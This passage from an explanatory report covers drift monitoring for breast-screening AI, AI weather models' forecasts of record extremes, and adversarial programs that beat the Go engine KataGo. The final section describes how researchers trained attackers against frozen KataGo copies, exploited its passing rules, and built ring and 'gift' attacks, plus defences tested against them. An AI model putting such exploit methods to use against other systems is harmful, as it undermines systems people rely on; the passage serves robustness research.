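With separate thresholds for the two versions, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the first reader. Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers screening had found, while the first reader recalled 261. Mia would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women with interval cancers. So the product could probably help in Grampian once adjusted to the machines.

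The calibration sample for the adjustment contained 16,204 examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer, and the maker needed 35 more cancers from after the upgrade. Screening in Grampian found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so 200 cancers represent about 25,000 examinations, well over a year's work for the region. Choosing a new threshold to restore the recall rate from before the upgrade would be quicker and need no diagnoses, but it would assume that the same kinds of women were attending and that the software still ranked them as well as before.

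### When the scores are too low

A Swiss study found an error in the opposite direction. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six sites with machines from three manufacturers. The software gives each mammogram a score up to 100. The researchers found that a threshold of 23 worked best for all the machines together, then found the best threshold for each machine. The table compares the results, counting only cancers that the radiologists had found at screening.

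| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

At the common threshold, the software missed more than a third of the cancers on the Philips images. Differences between the women don't seem to explain this, because the Philips scores were still about ten points lower on average after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. An executive at the software's maker told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the lower scores. But the Scottish case suggests that training on a manufacturer's images is not enough, because Mia's training data included Hologic images.

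Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers, so the software was probably also worse at ranking those images. The estimate is rough because it is based on 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues also used the same mammograms to choose the thresholds and measure the results, which tends to make the results look better than they are. The results still suggest that a programme might have to stop using AI on certain machines.

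The Scottish error would have been obvious in a live programme, because no screening service could recall half the women it screens. The Swiss error would have been easy to mistake for success, because a manager looking at the Philips site would have seen a low flag rate and little extra work for the radiologists.

Even after software has been tested on stored images from several hospitals, its scores can still shift when it is used on new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with more than three years of follow-up. The software found more cancers than the first reader, with only slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, and had to reset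 the threshold because the scores had shifted.

### Four places to look for drift

A hospital can look for drift in the software's inputs, its outputs, a sample of its answers that experts have checked, and patients' later outcomes. The checks later in this list give better evidence about accuracy but take longer.

Inputs are available immediately, and the simplest check is to record each image's machine, software version and settings and raise an alarm when one of them changes. In Grampian, this would have caught the upgrade on the first day. A hospital can also compare the images themselves. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The developers' statistical test responded most strongly to a sudden switch to another manufacturer's equipment, and the model's AUC fell on the new images.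 But an input check can also respond to a harmless difference, such as a new way of cropping images.

Outputs are just as quick to collect. Staff can track the average score, or the share of women the software would recall, separately for each machine. This would have revealed the jumps in Grampian. A change in outputs at least means the software is behaving differently. The change may be appropriate, for example if a programme starts inviting older women, who have more cancer.

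An audit measures accuracy directly, by comparing the software's answers with those of radiologists who read a random sample of examinations without seeing them. This works well for common findings but poorly for cancer. A random 1,000 examinations from Grampian would contain about eight cancers that screening had found and three that surfaced later. If the software caught six of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 35% to 97%. Auditors can include more examinations with high scores and correct for this afterwards, but missed cancers are mostly among the many with low scores. Auditors also can't label a cancer that is invisible on the mammogram.

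Waiting for outcomes solves that last problem. A biopsy soon settles whether a recalled woman has cancer. For women who are not recalled, the hospital has to wait for symptoms or the next screening round, and it needs a link to a cancer registry in case another hospital makes the diagnosis. One advantage over sepsis alerts is that a recall does not prevent the cancer it predicts, whereas treatment after an alert can prevent sepsis.

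### A running count of recalls

Recall rates vary from week to week by chance, so staff need a rule for deciding when a rise is real. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart provides one. It is a type of control chart, which factories have long used to check their products. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies such charts to medical images, in simulations with 100 new images a day for 60 days.

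Suppose a programme normally recalls 3% of women and wants an alarm if the rate rises to 6%. After each examination, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at 6% than at 3%:

recall: ln(0.06/0.03) = +0.693

no recall: ln(0.94/0.97) = −0.031

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 4. Without the floor, a long period with few recalls would push the sum far below zero, and a later rise in recalls would take longer to trigger the alarm. Starting from zero, eight recalls among 50 examinations would be enough to trigger it, whereas a programme with a 3% recall rate expects one or two.

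While the true rate is 3%, the sum tends to fall by about 0.010 per examination, and the floor keeps it near zero. If the rate rises to 6%, the average change becomes 0.06 × 0.693 − 0.94 × 0.031, or about +0.012. At that pace the sum would take roughly 330 examinations to climb from zero to 4, but in practice it takes slightly fewer because the floor stops it from falling below zero at the start. A programme that screens 100 women a day would get its alarm in three or four days.

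At this setting, the chart will also give a false alarm about once every 6,500 examinations, or about once every three months for the same programme. That may be tolerable if the response is a phone call to ask whether someone has upgraded a machine. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 6 makes false alarms more than seven times rarer, but a real shift then takes about 500 examinations to detect.

A large shift triggers the alarm much sooner. In Grampian, Mia's recall rate rose from roughly 11% to roughly 30%. A chart built the same way, with a baseline of 11% and an alarm for 22%, would detect that rise after about 35 examinations.

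For an error like the one on the Philips machine, staff need a second chart that responds to a fall. If the usual recall rate is 3% and the chart is set to detect 1.5%, each examination without a recall adds only 0.015 to the chart's score, so a true halving takes about 850 examinations to detect. At 100 a day, that is still only a couple of weeks. But few people complain about a lighter workload, so staff have to decide in advance to investigate a fall in recalls.

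### Missed cancers surface late

Software can get worse without changing its recall rate. If it starts to flag the same number of women but the wrong ones, both charts stay flat. The fault can show up only in the cancers, which are rare.

In MASAI's AI group, about eight women per 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% in a programme with the same cancer rate, interval cancers would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 per 1,000 women. A CUSUM chart designed for exactly this change, with the same alarm level of 4, would need about 23,000 examinations to raise an alarm, 70 times as many as the chart for recalls.

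A programme that screens 10,000 women a year would take more than two years to do that many examinations. The missed cancers would then take up to two more years to surface. By then, someone would probably have replaced the software or upgraded a machine, so the alarm might refer to a system no longer in use.

The number of cancers found at screening is an earlier sign, because biopsy results arrive soon after a recall. In this example it would fall from 6.4 to 5.6 per 1,000 women, but this is a small relative change, and the figure also falls if fewer of the women attending have cancer. Programmes could learn more by having two radiologists read a random share of the low-score mammograms, as they did before adopting the software. The second reader would find some of the cancers that the first reader and the software had missed, within days instead of years, though the extra reading would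 give up some of the 44% saving in work.

### COVID-19 and a chest X-ray model

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 to test whether hospitals can detect drift without waiting for outcomes. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that checked each X-ray for 14 findings. In March 2020 the hospitals began to see many patients with a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, while patients with other illnesses stayed away.

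The researchers compared two ways of detecting the change. One tracked the model's performance, using correct answers that another program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The other compared recent X-rays with earlier ones, without using correct answers. A neural network reduced each image to 512 numbers, and the researchers combined these with the model's 14 predictions for the image. A statistical test then measured the difference between the two groups. To check whether the difference was larger than chance would produce, the test repeatedly shuffled the X-rays between the groups and measured the difference again.

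The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed through the first wave of COVID-19. The comparison of images and predictions detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift and that hospitals should also monitor inputs.

That conclusion is right within limits, but a flat AUC does not necessarily mean that monitoring failed. The model may have continued to recognise the 14 findings well in patients with COVID-19, in which case the hospitals had no need to switch it off. But none of the 14 was COVID-19, so the AUC could not have shown that doctors now needed an answer the model did not give. Kore and colleagues recommend measuring performance again when an input alarm goes off, which seems sensible.

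Averages can also hide larger changes in performance on individual findings. In further experiments, the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients. When they added patients from one hospital site, the average performance measures changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately would be more sensitive, but the results are noisy and someone has to review them all.

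The input comparison also missed some changes. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they added male patients, the comparison detected a 40% increase with 4,000 X-rays, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large hospital group takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small hospital may need months. The test also did not correct for repeated use, so a hospital that ran it every month at the usual 5% significance level would expect a false alarm about every 20 months.

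Input monitoring can also protect an audit. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, to match the proportions among its patients. It finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9% of the alerts checked. If the hospital's patients become 90% female and it keeps the old quotas, it will still find 9%, although the true figure is about 19%. With an alarm for changes in the patient mix, the auditors would know to redraw their sample.

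Researchers have since studied which alarms matter. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) evaluates monitoring of chest X-rays when the correct answers are unavailable, and distinguishes shifts that a monitor can detect from those that are relevant to the task and those that do harm. The Scottish upgrade was all three. The arrival of COVID-19 was clearly detectable, but because the AUC stayed flat, it is uncertain whether the virus harmed the Canadian model's performance on its 14 findings.

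### Who keeps watch

Hospitals are in the best position to notice most of these changes. They know when an engineer upgrades a machine, they have the images, and they eventually learn which patients had cancer. But a small hospital may lack the cases and staff to check for them, as with the sepsis alert, and every hospital has to decide what to do after an alarm. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on health care safety, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle this before they introduce a tool, asking "Who has the authority?" (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). In a screening programme, someone needs the authority to go back to using two readers the same afternoon.

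A software maker can see patterns across many customers that a single hospital can't. If scores jumped at ten hospitals with the same X-ray machine, the maker could warn the rest. However, it usually depends on hospitals for data on patients' outcomes, and another company makes the X-ray machine. The software maker also has a commercial reason to delay announcing that its product has got worse.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers mostly test AI devices on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked which measures hospitals and companies follow after deployment, how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It wanted methods already in wide use with patients, and took comments until 1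 December 2025. The request proposed no new rules, and legal monitoring duties remained separate from it. The answers may have offered little, since the University of Maryland, which is working with the FDA on ways to evaluate AI devices, says that no standardised tools or datasets exist for monitoring them after deployment.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of their data and publish the results on public dashboards, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be ready soon. More than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, and the volunteer hospitals will use only some of them. These hospitals may also maintain their software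 better than average.

ECRI separately asks hospitals and clinicians to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. Such reports work for faults that someone can see, like a sudden rise in recalls. A radiologist can't report a cancer that nobody has noticed, and the doctor who diagnoses it two years later may not know that software helped to read the old mammogram.

The contract's 12 months of data should be enough to catch a jump in recall rates after an upgrade, and pooling hospitals would make it easier to tell a product fault from a change at one site. But 12 months is too short for interval cancers, so for breast screening software ECRI would need to keep following the women after the first dashboards appear, or ask hospitals to run the current software on mammograms from several years ago, as the researchers in Aberdeen did with Mia. Using old mammograms gives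 an answer sooner, but only about the machines the hospitals had at the time.

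## AI weather forecasts and record-breaking events

A weather centre can check a two-day forecast two days later, whereas a breast screening programme may wait years to learn which cancers its software missed. Researchers have therefore been able to test AI weather models more thoroughly than almost any other narrow system. On average, these models now beat the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades. It is less clear how well they forecast a heatwave or storm more extreme than any in their training data.

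### How a model learns the weather

A physics-based model solves equations for atmospheric motion on a grid. The best known is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its single high-resolution forecast is called HRES. Its ensemble adds 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to give a range of possible outcomes.

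AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast contain no such equations. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining old observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. During training, software compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. For a ten-day forecast, the network runs 40 times, with each prediction used as the input for the next.

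ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, works in much the same way. Its developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses, the best estimates of the atmosphere at a given moment from which forecasts start, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces an ensemble of forecasts by diffusion. Each run turns random noise step by step into one possible future state, so each forecast is different.

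The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and analysis over all places and times. AI models have an advantage on this score because their training minimises squared error directly. They also correct systematic errors in the physics models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares three-day temperature forecasts over land in 2022. On a standard score for ensembles, GenCast beat the physics-based IFS ensemble by 17%, and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 beat it by 25%. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the IFS ensemble's past errors, improved the ensemble's score by 14%, which is more than half the size of WeatherNext 2's lead.

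AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional physics-based system, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine energy companies. That comparison slightly overstates AIFS's advantage, because AIFS starts from an analysis that the physics-based system has to produce first.

AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and ECMWF added a 51-member AI ensemble that July (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded its physics-based system (ECMWF, *Confirmation*, 2026). It then stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. Google runs operational versions of GenCast and WeatherNext 2.

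### Training without strong cyclones

A global average error is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare weather. In one set of 4.6 million forecasts for land in 2020, only about one in 600 concerned a heat record. If GraphCast's errors on those records had been twice as large, its overall error for forecasts two days ahead would have risen from 0.975°C to about 0.98°C.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed storms from a model's training data to test what such an average can hide. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so the researchers deleted from one training set every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals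 (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones.

A second training set lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. A third lost strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, a fourth lost them only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. The researchers trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on storms from 2018 to 2023. Twenty of these storms had pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5, which is roughly Category 5.

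One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones took Lee's pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones made 255 forecasts from varied starting conditions. All of these forecasts had Lee weakening at first, and none took its pressure below 980 hPa within five days. Results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken towards strengths found in their training data.

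Removing a random quarter of the data did little harm, so the missing storms were the cause. The networks trained without strong cyclones still scored about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. A centre choosing a model by its global score could not have distinguished these networks from the others.

The training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. The relationship between wind and pressure also differs between the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without the western Pacific's strong storms predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained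 on the full data. Hassanzadeh told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that AI models can forecast an event without precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region". The researchers reached the same conclusion about the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024.

The experiment provides convincing evidence of why FourCastNet failed, but the gap in its training data was unusually wide. A current model has trained on many Category 5 cyclones, and the next record storm may be only slightly stronger than the previous record. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness, though they tested only FourCastNet, which dates from 2022.

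### Heat, cold and wind records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts on real record-breaking weather. For each land grid cell and calendar month, it takes the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as the records. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave covers many cells for several days.

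The study compared HRES with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, a model from Shanghai. The AI models were mostly better across all weather, but HRES was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every range, especially a few days ahead. The AI models also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold hardly at all.

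In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and reported the size of the errors. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts for records in 2020.

| Records | HRES, against ECMWF's analysis | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 0.87 | 1.42 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
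| Cold (°C) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.51 |

Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored each model against the dataset it was built on (the first two columns of figures). GraphCast's error on heat records was then about 60% larger than HRES's. But GraphCast is clearly more accurate on heat and cold when both models are scored against ERA5, while HRES is more accurate when both are scored against ECMWF's analysis. Only the result for wind is the same whichever dataset is used.

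ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis differ on what the weather was. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational analysis has a finer grid, which picks up mountain temperatures that ERA5 smooths out. When Zhang and colleagues scored all the models against ECMWF's analysis, including a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on it, HRES still performed best. Their result is therefore not just an artefact of scoring, although the reference in that check came from HRES's own system.

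### Why squared error hides a record

Suppose that on Monday the evidence leaves two equally likely temperatures for Wednesday, 36°C and 42°C, and the old record is 40°C. A forecast of 42°C has an expected squared error of 18, the average of 0 and 36. A forecast of 39°C is wrong by three degrees either way, so its expected squared error is only 9. In general, for a forecast f:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (average outcome − f)²

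The best choice of f is the average outcome, so a network trained on squared error learns to forecast 39°C and never predicts the record, even though the record has an even chance of being broken. The range of possible outcomes widens as forecasts look further ahead, which makes the smoothing stronger. In the data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, Fuxi's ten-day forecasts for 2020 contained 38 wind records, while ERA5 had 2,676. HRES forecast 4,681 because it simulates one possible future in full instead of averaging over many.

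Smoothing also explains part of the straight line. Suppose the best possible forecast is 38°C, and outcomes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2°C. Days that pass 40°C average about 41.1°C, so the forecast looks 3.1 degrees too low on those days. On days that pass 42°C, it looks 4.7 degrees too low. The forecast is unbiased over all days, and the growing error comes from selecting the hot days afterwards. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for any ideal forecast of the average, and conclude that growing errors alone are not evidence that AI models cannot extrapolate.

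Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES again performed better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues made a similar comparison for heat, which model performed better again depended on the reference.

But smoothing can't explain the results of the cyclone experiment, because all 25 networks had the same training objective and differed only in their data and random starting values. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that HRES stays reliable in new conditions because it is based on the laws of physics. A neural network has to extrapolate beyond its training data, and nothing in its training checks the result.

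### Forecasting a range of outcomes

If smoothing is the main problem, an AI model that forecasts a range of outcomes should do better on records. In the example above, half of its ensemble members would forecast 42°C. Zhang and colleagues doubted that forecasting a range would be enough, because such models learn from the same ERA5 data. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this view was too pessimistic, at least for heat.

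Wessel and colleagues scored the probabilities that each ensemble gave for heat records in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 24% lower than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of the record-breaking temperatures were higher than every IFS member had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every IFS member had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial chance of a temperature close to the one observed.

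These figures use ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Against ERA5, the AI models' lead shrank, and for some hours of the day it disappeared. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still better on records, by 10% to 19%. However, about half of the stations' records were hotter than every member of its ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble.

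Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. Their score was the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. The subtraction rewards spread that reflects real uncertainty. To focus on records, they first replaced every forecast or observed value short of the old record with the record itself. With a record of 40°C, an ensemble of 38, 39 and 43 becomes 40, 40 and 43. If the observed temperature is 37°C, it also becomes 40, and the third member counts as a false alarm.

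All four AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble, by 18% to 34% two days ahead and by 2% to 10% ten days ahead. Three of the four also forecast record wind better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse than the IFS ensemble. Two of the other three also did worse than the IFS ensemble ten days ahead for the winds that exceeded the record by the most.

These scores include days when no record was broken, which is fair because false alarms do harm. But those days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead. The model gave fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record was broken. Evidence on the most extreme heat is also limited. In all of 2022, only 28 readings exceeded the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, and some of those probably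 came from the same heatwave.

Distinguishing local records from events that are new to the whole planet makes the two lines of research easier to reconcile. London first reached forty degrees in 2022, but such heat was already common in southern Spain, and a global model has trained on data from both places. Sun's networks could likewise learn about strong cyclones from examples in another ocean, but not when the researchers removed those cyclones from the training data everywhere. Most of the records in these studies are local, so good results on them are reassuring about the next European heatwave but much less so about a cyclone stronger than any in ERA5.

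### Storm tracks, peak winds and hybrid models

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the IFS ensemble did. But it underestimated their strongest winds, while the IFS ensemble was within 10% of the reference on average. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and such winds are common in the training data even when the cyclone is exceptional.

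*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not for rare storms that turn abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Good average accuracy on cyclone tracks can therefore be misleading, just as good average accuracy over the globe can.

Hybrid models, which combine learned parts with physical equations, might extrapolate better, and ECMWF is exploring them. Adding physical rules to a network's training is less certain to help. Sun and colleagues checked FourCastNet's forecasts for a basic balance between wind and pressure that real cyclones obey. The forecasts broke it near the storm's centre whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones, so enforcing the balance might not have helped the networks trained without them. Giving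 more weight to rare storms cannot help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues think it more promising to simulate extreme storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data.

### Two kinds of model and a quick answer

ECMWF runs its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. It still calls the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail, because that ensemble uses a 9 km grid while the AI ensemble started on a 31 km grid. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Erich Fischer, another of Zhang's co-authors, describing their study as a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

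ECMWF built its operational verification tools into AIFS from the start, according to *AIFS* (2024), the first description of the model. Every morning, a forecasting centre can score the previous day's forecasts by region and forecast range, and compare the two systems on the same weather. On the grid that Zhang and colleagues used, each new analysis provides reference values for 244,450 land cells. A faulty upgrade that made temperature forecasts two degrees too warm would be obvious within days.

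Daily scores are much weaker protection against failures on unprecedented weather. The networks trained without strong cyclones would have passed every check until one formed, and their forecasts for Hurricane Lee gave no sign of error. Comparing them with a physics-based forecast of the same storm gives that sign while there is still time to issue a warning, because the two disagree. Running several AI models together is a poor substitute for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they share training data.

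On present evidence, when the AI and physics-based ensembles disagree about a cyclone, forecasters could reasonably take its likely path from the AI ensemble and give more weight to the physics-based one for its peak winds. That advice could be out of date within a season or two. The studies of heat records used forecasts from 2022, and ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its physics-based ensemble and released a new version of AIFS.

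## Go programs that lose to unusual opponents

An opponent in a game can search for positions that a program handles badly, whereas rare weather exposes a forecasting model's weaknesses only by chance. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit such positions against KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The new program beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it loses to amateurs.

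### How KataGo got its rating

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

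Go players and programs have Elo ratings, which summarise their results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

KataGo's networks get their ratings by playing one another. To place them on the human scale, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, compared them through an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four top professionals and had lost to KataGo. They estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, more than 600 points above the best human. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

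Every set of games in that chain was between strong players trying to play well, so the rating is based only on positions that arise in such games. Each player's rating is also a single number, which assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones too.

The rating is a good guide to ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

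### An opponent trained on one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program entirely in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo, because the attacker would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. As the attacker improved, the researchers switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more before each move.

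One early attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too soon and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and that attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But the ban created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who cannot pass can be forced to move first.

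Further training against the patched KataGo produced a much stronger attack, which also worked on the unpatched version. Without search, the unpatched version lost all 1,000 games. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

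The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of its own. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group, which an amateur would do easily. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole loop.

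More search helps KataGo avoid these losses but doesn't prevent them all. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a correct move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker beat a KataGo with more search by setting deeper traps, in which KataGo made the decisive mistake about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five such positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

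The attacker ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Its search incorrectly modelled human opponents as moving like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 100,000, and the gap between a novice and KataGo is probably larger than that. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, while amateurs beat the attacker, a circular pattern like rock-paper-scissors.

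Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server, and won again after giving it a nine-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had already beaten it at 100,000 visits per move, so that can be true only of official matches.

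### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The table shows how often attackers beat each program.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
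| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a transformer network | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% |
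| New program with a transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Wu had introduced the first of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%, began from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. But after more training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Wu later added positions from newer attacks, and the researchers beat the resulting program with a larger, oblong ring.

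The researchers also found the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which a human wouldn't do. A rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing, so a dead enemy group comes back to life.

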